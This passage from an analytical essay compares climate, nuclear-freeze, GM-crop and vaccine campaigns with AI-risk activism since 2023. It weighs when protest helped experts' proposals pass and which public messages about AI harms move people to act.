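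Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, guesses that protest raised the probability of Britain's 2019 emissions policies by 40 to 70 percentage points. He spent only a few hours on each case, invited corrections, and disclosed that he had taken part in AI protests. The estimate looks too high for the chance that Britain would ever adopt the target, because the government had commissioned the advice and would probably have accepted it within a year or two. It is more plausible for the chance that the law would pass before Theresa May left office.

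Earlier lay campaigning deserves more credit than the 2019 occupation. Friends of the Earth began campaigning for a climate law in 2005, asking supporters to lobby their MPs, and the main parties competed to support it. The 2008 act let ministers tighten the target with a short order, so in 2019 the experts already had an official way to get their report's proposal into law, which American climate experts had lacked in 2009.

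### Insulation and oil licences

Insulate Britain began blocking the M25 and other roads in September 2021. Like the freeze campaign, it took up a dull measure that specialists already backed. The Climate Change Committee had for years urged governments to revive home insulation, as installations had collapsed after ministers cut the main schemes in 2012. The group wanted the state to insulate all social housing by 2025 and to produce a plan for insulating all remaining homes by 2030.

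In polls, large majorities opposed Insulate Britain. But Colin Davis, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, found that British newspapers mentioned insulation about twice as often after the group's protests began, even when he excluded mentions of its name. Attention rose while popularity fell, as in the experiments on extreme protest.

Any effect of the protests on energy policy is difficult to trace. In November 2022 the government promised £6 billion for energy efficiency from 2025, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine had by then pushed gas bills to record levels, which gave ministers a much stronger reason to act. The protests had a clearer effect on protest law. Nadel reports that the last Conservative government cited Insulate Britain, Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil to justify its restrictions, which have led to longer prison sentences for activists.

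Just Stop Oil has a better claim to success. It began protesting in February 2022, Labour adopted its demand for no new oil and gas licences in 2023, and Labour won the 2024 election. Ministers have since stopped issuing licences to explore new fields, but they allow some extra drilling linked to existing ones, and a company that already has a licence can still ask to develop its field. In September 2026, ministers were still due to decide on two such projects, Rosebank and Jackdaw (Wingate, 2026, *Burnham affirms climate commitments*). Just Stop Oil therefore goes too far when it describes its demand for an end to all new oil and gas projects as government policy.

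The idea also had expert support before the group existed. In May 2021 the International Energy Agency, which advises mostly rich governments, published a route to global net zero that needed no new oil and gas fields beyond those already approved. Labour may have found that report, and the money it hoped to raise from taxing oil companies, more persuasive than the group's protests. Nadel leads Social Change Lab, which generally finds benefits in disruptive protest, but he thinks it is nearly impossible to connect one group's actions to the policy.

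A 2023 YouGov poll found that 64% of people disapproved of Just Stop Oil, and Conservative ministers attacked Labour for taking money from Dale Vince, a green energy businessman who had also funded the group. Labour condemned the protests but kept the licence ban, and won the election with a large majority. The result shows that Labour could win despite its link to the protesters, but not that voters approved of the ban, since they were mostly thinking about other things.

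### How climate became a party issue

Protesters probably didn't cause the split between the parties over climate in the United States, because disruptive climate protest was rare when it happened. Both presidential candidates supported cap and trade in 2008. In 2010 no Republican senator would support any version of it, and by 2012 the Republican nominee, Mitt Romney, who had once been open to cap and trade, was questioning whether people cause global warming. The crowds who shouted at members of Congress in the summer of 2009 belonged to the Tea Party, a conservative movement that opposed the cap-and-trade bill.

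Skocpol blames wealthy conservative donors and advocacy groups, who worked with Tea Party activists to stop Republican politicians from compromising. She adds that the insiders' bill did much to provoke and mobilise these opponents. This is evidence against the idea that experts can keep a proposal out of party politics by excluding the public. USCAP had recruited large companies and courted Republicans, but the issue still split the parties within two years.

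Democratic politicians may also have contributed to Republican voters' scepticism about climate change. In a 2021 study, Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula compared decades of news coverage with polls and found that this scepticism grew after coverage of Democratic politicians who called for action. Organised climate sceptics appeared in the news less often and seemed to matter less.

Partisan division has made climate laws less durable. The Inflation Reduction Act passed without any Republican votes, and in July 2025 a Republican Congress ended many of its clean energy subsidies early with no support from Democrats.

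Britain's parties agreed on climate policy for much longer. In 2008 only a handful of MPs voted against the Climate Change Act, and the agreement lasted through the most disruptive years of protest. It began to weaken in 2023, after the Conservatives narrowly kept a London seat by campaigning against a charge on older, more polluting vehicles. Two months later the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, delayed the phase-out of new petrol cars. In March 2025 his successor as party leader, Kemi Badenoch, called net zero by 2050 impossible, and in October she promised to repeal the Climate Change Act if her party won a majority. Ward (2025) disputes her reasons in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*.

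Just Stop Oil had held its last protest that April. Badenoch's stated objection was to the cost, and the Conservatives were losing voters to Reform UK, which is further to the right and wants to scrap net zero. Competition between the two parties explains the timing better than protest does. Protesters may have made the cause easier to attack, but the earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether disruptive protest lowers support for climate policies. Nobody has produced a British equivalent of Meng and Rode's estimate for lobbying, so how to divide the blame is a matter of judgement.

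The speed of the 2019 law caused trouble later. Badenoch said in January 2025 that the Conservatives had put the target into law before working out how to meet it. Parliament had approved it in an afternoon, without a plan or a recorded vote, which meant few MPs had had to defend it to their constituents. If the protests hurried ministers, they helped put the experts' target into law but also gave its opponents one of their better arguments.

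The public is less divided over net zero than politicians are. The University of Manchester's *Abandoning net zero could backfire on Labour, new research warns* reports that the consensus between parties has largely collapsed, but that most Reform voters do not necessarily oppose climate action. Labour could lose votes to the Greens if it weakened the target to attract Reform voters. Andy Burnham, prime minister since the summer of 2026, has so far kept the target. Wingate quotes him saying that his commitment "completely stands", and Dennis (2026), in *Andy Burnham reaffirms commitment to 2050 net zero target*, reports that he is determined to meet it. The law's survival may depend on the next general election, due by August 2029.

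## What separates the cases where alarm helped from those where it harmed?

In Britain in 2019, protesters and the government's expert advisers pressed for the same kind of change, and ministers chose the advisers' date. Other movements worked less easily with specialists. The table compares five campaigns, two of them about vaccines. It leaves out the American cap-and-trade bill of 2009, which had hardly any lay campaign behind it but is a useful example of how experts fare without one.

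| | Nuclear freeze, US | GM crops, Europe | DPT vaccine, US | MMR vaccine, Britain | Net zero, Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigners demanded | Mutual halt to testing, production and deployment | No GM crops | Safer vaccine, compensation, right to sue | Three separate injections | Net zero by 2025 |
| Experts proposed | Test ban, SALT II, studies of verification | Crop-by-crop safety checks | Steady supply, with compensation | One combined injection | Net zero by 2050 |
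| Same direction? | Yes, but experts wanted smaller steps | No | Mostly | No | Yes, but 25 years apart |
| Did the alarming claim hold up? | Danger of war, yes; nuclear winter, in part | Unsafe food, no; harm to wildlife, for two crops of three | Permanent brain damage, mostly no; harsh vaccine, yes | No | Danger of warming, yes |
| Political allies | Mostly Democrats | Enough governments to block approvals | Both parties | Few | All main parties |
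| Credibility | Forsberg kept hers; Sagan lost some | Regulators lost trust; so did Pusztai and Séralini | Parents had enough to help write the law | Wakefield lost his | Protesters unpopular; no clear harm to experts |
| Adoption | Non-binding House vote; halt to tests in 1992 | Stricter law in 2001 | Compensation law in 1986 | None in Britain | Law in June 2019 |

Five conditions, all with exceptions, might explain why some of these campaigns helped the experts more than others: the campaign's demand matches the experts' proposal, its central claim survives scrutiny, the experts have a worked-out measure ready, allies come from more than one party, and the experts remain visibly separate from radicals.

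### Five conditions and their exceptions

Agreement between campaigners and experts mostly affects what a law says. Politicians seldom give a campaign everything it asks for, so it matters whether a partial concession moves policy towards what experts want. In Britain, any concession to Extinction Rebellion meant a faster or firmer target, which suited the Climate Change Committee. In Europe, any concession to GM opponents meant fewer approvals, but plant breeders wanted more. In 1986, American parents prioritised compensation and paediatricians prioritised a steady supply of vaccine, but one law could provide both.

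Agreement among campaigners, or between them and specialists, doesn't determine whether a law passes. European governments tightened GM rules against the wishes of most specialists. The nuclear freeze campaign broadly agreed with the arms controllers but got only a non-binding vote. Washington State voters rejected the 2018 carbon fee even though unions, tribes and most environmental groups supported it together.

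Campaigners also won laws when their claims were weak. American parents won the 1986 Act with a claim about brain damage that genetic research later undermined, and European opponents of GM food won their laws while many shoppers wrongly believed it was unsafe. The cap-and-trade bill failed even though its supporters were right about global warming, so a sound claim is not enough to win a law.

Scrutiny affects a claim's credibility more than its adoption. Other scientists lost confidence in Wakefield, Pusztai and Séralini, whereas the StarLink campaigners' finding held up. But a claim can still influence policy after it loses credibility. Wakefield's advice on MMR reached an American presidential order sixteen years after he lost his medical licence. False claims can also harm researchers who did not make them, as when some vaccine safety researchers became wary of publishing preliminary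 results. A campaign could therefore win a law that an expert supports and still make her own work harder.

A finished proposal helps most when an opportunity arrives suddenly, as it did for the Climate Change Committee in 2019. The arms control specialists of 1982 had not done the studies that a full freeze required, and the campaign was past its peak by the time seismologists gave Congress something specific to support. The parents and paediatricians had no finished scheme in 1982 either, but they had more than four years to write one.

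Complete plans also fail. The cap-and-trade proposal failed even though the companies and environmental groups behind it had a detailed blueprint. The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946, would have put dangerous atomic work under an international body. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports that scholars blame the plan's failure on Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, secrecy and domestic politics. European regulators had a crop-by-crop procedure from 1990, but governments ignored many of its results.

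Support from more than one party seems to affect how long a law lasts more than whether it passes. A Democratic House passed the 1986 vaccine law, a Republican president signed it, and it still governs compensation. The Inflation Reduction Act passed without Republican votes, and Congress cut it back within three years. Allies can also withdraw, as Republican senators did with cap and trade, or have too little influence. The nuclear freeze had a Republican co-sponsor in the Senate, Mark Hatfield, but the White House organised against it. GM opponents had an easier task because they needed only enough European governments to block a vote.

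Experts' distance from radicals does not fully explain which cases went well. Experts who kept their distance did well in Britain, where the Climate Change Committee was clearly separate from Extinction Rebellion. But Forsberg led the nuclear freeze campaign, and a Republican administration still asked for her advice. The paediatricians of the 1980s worked on a bill with angry parents. Distance did not help the cap-and-trade insiders, who had no radicals near them.

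Experts can't always arrange this separation. *We stand in the Luddite legacy*, a study of British anti-GM protests between 1996 and 2016, found that where activists destroyed crops depended mainly on where GM crops were growing, and that they did so more after the government licensed its field trials. Ecologists had asked for that research, so their own proposal gave activists crops to destroy.

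### Larger samples

Five campaigns are too few to test a rule reliably, because one exception can break it and a perfect fit may be luck. In *The Policy Impact of Social Movements*, Giugni and Yamasaki (2009) examined 30 periods of unusually strong or weak protest by the ecology, antinuclear or peace movements in the United States, Italy and Switzerland between 1975 and 1995. For each period, they recorded whether protest was strong, public opinion was favourable and sympathetic parties were strong in parliament. They then looked for the combinations that came before a change in policy.

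Protest alone was never enough to change policy. Environmental policy changed after three of the four peaks in ecology protest and after none of the five lulls. Military policy changed after only one of the six peaks in peace protest, but after five of the seven lulls. Nuclear energy policy changed after one of four peaks and one of four lulls. The researchers think governments find it hardest to give way on matters close to national security, which would make campaigning on AI harder if governments come to see it mainly as a military technology.

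The study also complicates the condition about allies, because all three environmental changes came when sympathetic parties were weak in the legislature. But it measured allies by the seats held by Democrats in the United States and by left-wing parties in the other two countries, adjusted for the number of parties. That differs from support across party lines, and a slightly different cutoff between strong and weak could have changed the result.

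The choice of outcome matters as much. Giugni and Yamasaki recorded no policy change after the American peace protests of 1981–83, when the nuclear freeze campaign was at its height. They allowed two years for military policy to change, so the 1992 halt to nuclear tests came too late to count.

Giugni (2007), in *Useless Protest?*, found that American protest had no measurable effect on policy by itself, but that environmental spending tended to rise when protest coincided with supportive statements by politicians and favourable public opinion. He advised caution because he had at most 20 yearly observations for each test and could not account for other explanations. The University of Washington's *Research shows protests get action on the environment* (2004) reports that Jon Agnone, a doctoral student, analysed 406 pro-environmental bills that Congress passed between 1960 and 1994 and concluded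 that protest had done more to get such bills passed than working inside the system. The two studies cover overlapping years in the same country but measure different outcomes, since Giugni looked at spending and Agnone at the passage of bills.

### Putting numbers on history

In 2023, Harrison tried to estimate how much protest had raised the probability of particular events. He gave a range of 30 to 50 percentage points for Europe's halt to GM approvals, so if governments had a 40% chance of stopping approvals anyway, protest raised it to between 70% and 90%. He gave 20 to 40 points for Reagan's move towards the freeze and 5 to 15 for the treaties that followed. His lowest range is 1 to 10 points, for the tightening from 1990 of international rules on CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer. His highest is 40 to 70 points, for Britain's 2019 climate policies.

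These are one person's judgements, with no statistical margin of error. Harrison spent only two to five hours on most cases, and his account of the freeze gets the order of events wrong. He writes that Reagan went from suggesting that the Soviets had manipulated protesters to telling the protesters "I'm with you". Reagan made the second remark in April 1982, before he made his best-known accusations about foreign agents that autumn.

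Harrison put far more work into GM crops, reading for 70 to 80 hours and surveying six historians, but his GM range is 20 points wide, the same width as his range for Reagan. More reading can correct factual errors, but it can't show what European governments would have done without Greenpeace.

The figures may also be too high. Jobst Heitzig, a reader, noticed that Harrison had originally defined influence as 100% minus the probability of the event without protests. This definition assumes that the event was certain to happen with protests. Suppose a ban had a 60% chance without protests and a 75% chance with them. The protests added 15 percentage points, but the original formula gives 40. Harrison accepted the point and revised his text.

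Harrison's choice of cases is a bigger problem than his own part in AI protests. He looked for technologies that had faced a protest movement and that governments or companies had restrained, so his list can't show how often such movements fail. New Zealand would have been a useful addition, because opponents of GM crops there pressed the government to make a moratorium permanent, lost, and largely stopped protesting, according to *If You Plant It, They Will Come* in Sociology Lens.

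Harrison also drew on a survey of 120 academics about how protest movements influence policymakers. In it, 67% called a sympathetic government at least quite important, and 64% said the same of public opinion. The answers fit Giugni's findings, though many of the academics probably had the same famous campaigns in mind.

### Events nobody planned

Campaigners also benefit from events they did not cause, as opponents of GM food did from mad cow disease. The Sentience Institute, which published its own case study of GM food, concluded that a safety incident can turn people against an unrelated technology. Most of Italy's big parties supported nuclear power until the Chernobyl accident in 1986. Nearly all of them had changed sides before a referendum the following year. Protest surged at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the change the protesters caused.

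A reviewer of Giugni's 2004 book, *Social Protest and Policy Change*, noted that whatever provokes a movement also tends to shift public opinion and policy directly. In *How to Save the World*, a paper on campaigns against nuclear weapons, Meyer adds that peace movements have tended to appear when military spending is rising. That may be why policy so rarely changed after peaks in peace protest, since governments were already determined to spend more.

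Meyer also argues that specialists usually turn to the public when they are losing an argument among themselves. If so, the proposals that attract campaigns are often already in trouble, and a simple comparison with proposals that had no campaign would make campaigning look less useful than it is. But people write more books about campaigns that seem to have won, which has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

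Meyer notes that politicians prefer to take credit for changes themselves, especially on national security, so their memoirs are poor evidence that protest had no effect. He would look instead for policy shifts that are hard to explain without the movement.

### How AI differs

Even a reliable rule about these movements might not apply to AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses nuclear arms control as its main model because rival superpowers managed to build agreements they could verify, but it concedes that no historical analogy fits AI perfectly. Hatz is more positive about imperfect analogies, arguing that it is useful to learn why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

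Governments built nuclear weapons, so two governments could agree to stop testing them. Private companies build the leading AI models, so a treaty on AI would also need national laws that bind those companies. Shoppers are unlikely to have as much influence over AI developers as they had over British supermarkets. Harrison doubted that consumer campaigns could stop AI development, because developers were willing to lose money for years and many people used their products for free.

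AI companies can also afford more lobbying. Harrison reported that biotech firms spent over $140 million on US lobbying between 1998 and 2003, about $23 million a year, and in 2023 thought that AI lobbying was probably no larger. A reader replied that American technology lobbying came to $957 million in 2023 alone, though only part of that concerned AI.

Commercial and military rivalry both discourage countries from limiting AI. GM crops had little military value, so a European government that refused them risked a trade dispute but not its security. A limit on AI would have to be mutual and verifiable, like Forsberg's nuclear freeze, and Hatz reports that researchers find monitoring chips more promising than monitoring software.

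Researchers also disagree about how large the risk from AI is. Hiroshima showed everybody in 1945 what an atomic bomb could do, and Hatz finds that many scholars consider the lack of a comparable consensus on AI an obstacle to international control. A legislator could ask a national academy whether MMR caused autism and get a clear answer, but equally qualified people will give very different answers about how likely AI is to cause human extinction.

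Some differences favour AI campaigners. Meyer observes that state and local officials had no direct control over nuclear weapons policy, so a town's vote for the freeze could only send a message to Washington. American states can regulate AI developers themselves. Harrison thought in 2023 that states were unlikely to compete to have the strictest rules, but Illinois has since gone further than California by requiring outside audits.

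Because researchers disagree, nobody can yet tell whether a campaign's claim about extinction will survive scrutiny, which makes one of the five conditions hard to use in advance. Campaigners can still make claims that people can check now. The StarLink coalition only had to prove that the maize was in the taco shells, not that it was dangerous. An AI campaign could similarly show that a company had skipped a safety test it had promised to run.

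## Who has campaigned on AI risk since 2023, and do they want what researchers propose?

Campaigning on AI risk began with experts collecting signatures. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale dangers, published a letter asking every AI lab to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. If the labs refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, though the organisers had to remove some forged signatures.

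Most coverage of the letter was about the six-month pause, which no lab carried out. The letter also listed measures much closer to what researchers propose now, including audits by outside experts, government tracking of large pools of computing power, and legal liability for harm. These got little attention. In this small case, the demand for a pause crowded out the other proposals, but lay people didn't cause that, since specialists had backed both.

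In May 2023 another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, shortened the message to one sentence, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, count more than 100 AI professors among the signatories. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. The statement was easy for them to sign because it contained no proposal.

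### From signatures to marches

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in spring 2023. The group wants a treaty that would halt training of the most powerful general AI systems until their developers can show they are safe. PauseAI US is a separate organisation. Its organising director, Felix de Simone, told Transformer that it welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they agree with its solutions. Both groups avoid breaking the law. One writer in a LessWrong forum discussion, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, expects the two groups to share a reputation as long as they share a name, whatever disclaimers they issue.

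Stop AI, founded in 2024, has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. It wants governments to permanently ban artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most human work. ControlAI, based in London, mostly lobbies politicians. Three full-time staff persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties to back binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, also gave evidence to a Canadian House of Commons committee early in 2026, according to the Contentious Politics of AI Network's newsletter on opposition to AI, *Monthly contestation updates* (2026).

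*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, helped bring AI risk to a wider public when it came out in September 2025. The institute has studied the dangers of advanced AI for over twenty years. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for a worldwide halt to advanced AI development, and they would make it illegal to have more than about eight of the best 2024 chips without monitoring.

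The same month, a handful of activists in the San Francisco area, Britain and India went on hunger strike, putting their demands to companies instead of governments. Michaël Trazzi, who later organised the Stop the AI Race march, fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's London office. He wanted its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to promise to stop if the other big developers did. He told Transformer that he had been to a small, brief PauseAI protest and wanted to do something harder to ignore. Hassabis has since backed a pause in principle, according to Real Media's *Pull the Plug*, but nobody has shown that the fast influenced him.

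In October the Future of Life Institute published a second statement, which called for a ban on superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at nearly everything) until the public strongly supports building it and scientists broadly agree that developers can do so safely. Its signatories included the deep learning pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, former Donald Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 people had signed by the end of the year.

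Far fewer people marched. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, said in 2024 that its protests were small because people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". About 300 people attended a London march on 28 February 2026, which ended with a model people's assembly. The Contentious Politics of AI Network called it the biggest anti-AI protest ever. Transformer reported that a San Francisco crowd that spring would have fitted into a couple of commuter train carriages. Trazzi's march followed in July, and a national walkout was planned for October.

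Little is public about what these groups spend, but their resources seem to vary enormously. Politico reported in 2024 that the Future of Life Institute had received about $660 million in cryptocurrency from one donor. Social Change Lab raised around $240,000 in a year for all its work on AI, climate and animal rights, according to its funding appeal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. With a small staff, ControlAI persuaded a hundred parliamentarians, one at a time, to sign its statement, though signing commits a politician to very little.

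### Insiders go public

In 2026 the most effective warnings came from employees of AI companies. On 28 July more than 1,100 of them published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter on automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" this development, which is close to what verification researchers want. They left open whether and when anyone should slow down.

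Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, having worked there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Coxon wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Days later Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimated a more than one in ten chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years, although he judged current models low-risk. CBS, the BBC and the Guardian reported it.

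Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown that same month. Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call, Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (2026). In November Amodei gave details in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

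These insiders are not lay advocates, but they did more for lay advocacy than any march had, since Coxon's post helped set off the rush to join PauseAI UK. An insider's warning is weaker, though, when the speaker's employer keeps building the technology. Two Oxford professors, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), argue in *Expert Comment* that a public which funds and fuels AI should demand more than promises of economic growth from companies that warn of its existential risks. This complaint applied less to Coxon, who had resigned, than to Amodei.

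### Demands and proposals

The table sets each demand beside the nearest of the researchers' six technical proposals, which range from model evaluations to verified limits on training.

| Campaign | Demand | Nearest technical proposal | How they compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Six-month halt above GPT-4; audited safety rules | Outside audits, verified limits | Agrees on audits; halt goes further |
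| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make the risk a global priority | None | Names a problem, no measure |
| PauseAI | Treaty halting the most powerful training until it is safe | Verified limits | Goes further |
| Stop AI | Permanent ban on artificial general intelligence | Verified limits | Goes much further |
| ControlAI | Binding rules on the most powerful systems; no superintelligence | Evaluations, verified limits | Agrees on rules; ban goes further |
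| Yudkowsky and Soares | Worldwide halt; monitoring above about eight top chips | Verified limits | Goes much further |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Ban until scientists agree and the public consents | Verified limits | Goes further |
| Hunger strike at DeepMind; Stop the AI Race | Each company stops if the others do | Verified limits | Agrees on a mutual halt; relies on promises |
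| *Pacing the Frontier* | International work on tools for slowing down | Verified limits | Agrees |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Outside testing, power to block training, short waits | Evaluations, outside audits | Agrees; stops short of a pause |
| Pull the Plug | Citizens' assemblies to decide how AI is used | None | Concerns something else: who decides |
| QuitGPT | Boycott of ChatGPT over donations to Donald Trump | None | Concerns something else: party politics |
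| Local data-centre campaigns | Stop or move a building | None | Concerns something else: power, water, noise |

Almost every group that campaigns on extinction wants some kind of limit on training. They disagree mainly about how long it should last. Signatories of the 2023 open letter asked for six months, PauseAI wants the limit to last until safety is proven, and Stop AI wants it to be permanent.

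Verified limits are also the least developed of the six proposals. A limit of eight chips would apply to sites more than a thousand times smaller than satellites can reliably find, so inspectors would have to track individual chips. Campaigners are in much the same position as Forsberg in 1982, when Garwin said nobody had done the studies, but more than a thousand people in the AI industry have now asked for such studies.

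Very few people march for incident reporting or published safety frameworks, although states have begun to put these measures into law. That may not matter much, because a politician who wants to give PauseAI something short of a treaty could offer audits or a reporting rule, and researchers would be pleased with either.

Concessions to the other campaigns would not necessarily make AI models safer. Opposition to data centres is much larger than the movement against extinction risk, with more than 800 community groups in 49 states. One petition in a small Pennsylvania town stopped a data centre project after gathering over 1,800 signatures, six times the number of people who marched in London. The Contentious Politics of AI Network reports that, after months of complaints about electricity bills, Anthropic promised to cover the extra energy costs that its data centres create, and most of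 the other big technology companies signed a similar pledge. These pledges may well benefit customers, but they don't change how safe the models are.

Local campaigns could still slow AI development by accident, since opponents stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025. But developers can often build somewhere else, and a delay caused by a water dispute has nothing to do with how dangerous a model is. Social Change Lab observed in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that campaigns against specific AI harms had won local victories, such as San Francisco's ban on facial recognition, but had not united as climate campaigns did. Leicht expects that anyone who unites them will have to draw on worries about jobs, the environment and inequality, because public support for AI regulation does not come mainly from the researchers' arguments.

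### What worries researchers

Researchers worry about more than extinction. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a study in which experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nothing much changes. According to the underlying paper, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), practical precautions would still leave several above 10%, including dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

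This overlaps a good deal with what data-centre campaigners and unions say, but partly because the threshold for a catastrophe is low, at either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. A recession can cost $100 billion without threatening anybody's survival, so an expert who ranks unemployment among the catastrophic risks may not think it matters as much as losing control of AI.

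AI researchers are divided on the risk of extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median probability of 5% to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The mean was much higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures.

Members of the public often give higher estimates of the risk. SmarterArticles cites an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Among those who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful. In an older poll quoted by Wilson, who writes about public outreach on AI, 22% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years, yet 72% worried about AI little or not at all. In a British survey that asked people,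 unprompted, to name the three most likely causes of human extinction, 9% mentioned AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction.

People will agree that AI might kill everyone when a pollster asks, but then stop thinking about it. Campaigners need to know which message leads people to act.

### The Social Change Lab trial

In March 2026, Social Change Lab ran a preregistered trial with 3,467 British adults to test how reading about different AI harms affects willingness to act. Each participant read about one harm, chosen at random. On an index that ran up to 100, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to human relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score.

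The top harm scored exactly 100, so the index presumably ranks harms against each other, and a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would protest. By the end, more than a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, a high figure for an online study. That figure combines all the groups, so it doesn't show that people signed because of what they had read about power stations or extinction.

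People were not most willing to act on the issue that concerned them most. The Contentious Politics of AI Network describes Social Change Lab research, probably the same trial, in which AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern. The network infers in its newsletter that warfare is the most likely cause of protest, but the environment ranked first on the index. People may worry most about autonomous weapons but see no way to act on them, whereas residents can go to a planning meeting about a data centre.

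The trial is the best evidence on this question because it was randomized, but it tested only one country at one time. Social Change Lab had planned to run it in the United States as well, with about 1,600 people in each country, according to its appeal on Manifund. No American trial of this kind exists yet.

### Choosing between messages

The closest American evidence comes from Trippenbach and colleagues, who worked for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed closely by messages about children, which had the most consistent results. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those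 about inequality, mental health and extinction did worst.

The method makes people choose between messages, so it produces a clear ranking, but it cannot show whether even the winning message would make anyone write to Congress. Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of each one mattered a lot. One odd message about a chatbot therapist lowered the mental health score, and the other two averaged about zero, the midpoint.

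Trippenbach and colleagues say in their abstract that extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in their detailed results it was the weakest or second-weakest for most groups and fourth out of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

Their second source was a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Sixty percent of respondents were worried about AI's effect on human relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. The survey measured worry, so it is weaker evidence about action than the British trial.

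Jobs came first in the American message test but scored only 58 in Britain. People in the American focus groups cared about jobs, but they often thought it was up to them to retrain and rarely connected the problem to politics. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* found that seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic effects, but they were somewhat less worried about their own jobs.

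Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why messages about extinction do badly. People avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The argument about death is the weakest. It relies on terror management theory, the idea that reminders of death make people cling to their existing beliefs, and *Many Labs 4* (2022), a replication project in 21 laboratories, failed to reproduce the theory's central effect.

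The argument from experience has better support. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 letter, the extinction statement and the first international AI safety summit, then rose in late August 2025 after news reports about suicides linked to chatbots. The researchers also address an awkward exception, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which got millions of Americans to think about nuclear war. They argue that viewers knew about Hiroshima and that many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. The freeze campaign also addressed a public with this knowledge and experience.

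### Experiments that found otherwise

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich (2025) ran three experiments in which 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about either the catastrophic risks of AI, its present harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe and did not reduce concern about present harms, which worried participants much more throughout. This counts against the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from discrimination and job losses.

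A message about a future disaster can also be compelling if it is specific. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports an experiment that compared several stories of harm. The most compelling was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was the only invented story, and the others came from real news reports. So people don't seem to reject a danger just because it hasn't happened yet.

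That result is useful to researchers because weapons are one of the few subjects that worry both them and the public. Model evaluations test whether a system could help somebody make a chemical or biological weapon. Campaigners concerned about such weapons could ask for those tests by name without first having to convince anyone of an argument about superintelligence.

The strongest apparent evidence that the extinction message persuades people comes from a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke about his book for 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him for 35 minutes using objections collected from colleagues. Around 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same anonymous survey before and after. It asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent loss of human power if companies went largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the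 40–60% band to the 60–80% band.

The average estimate rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer. Newcomers' estimates moved most. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts found the counterarguments more useful, though two people are too few to support any explanation.

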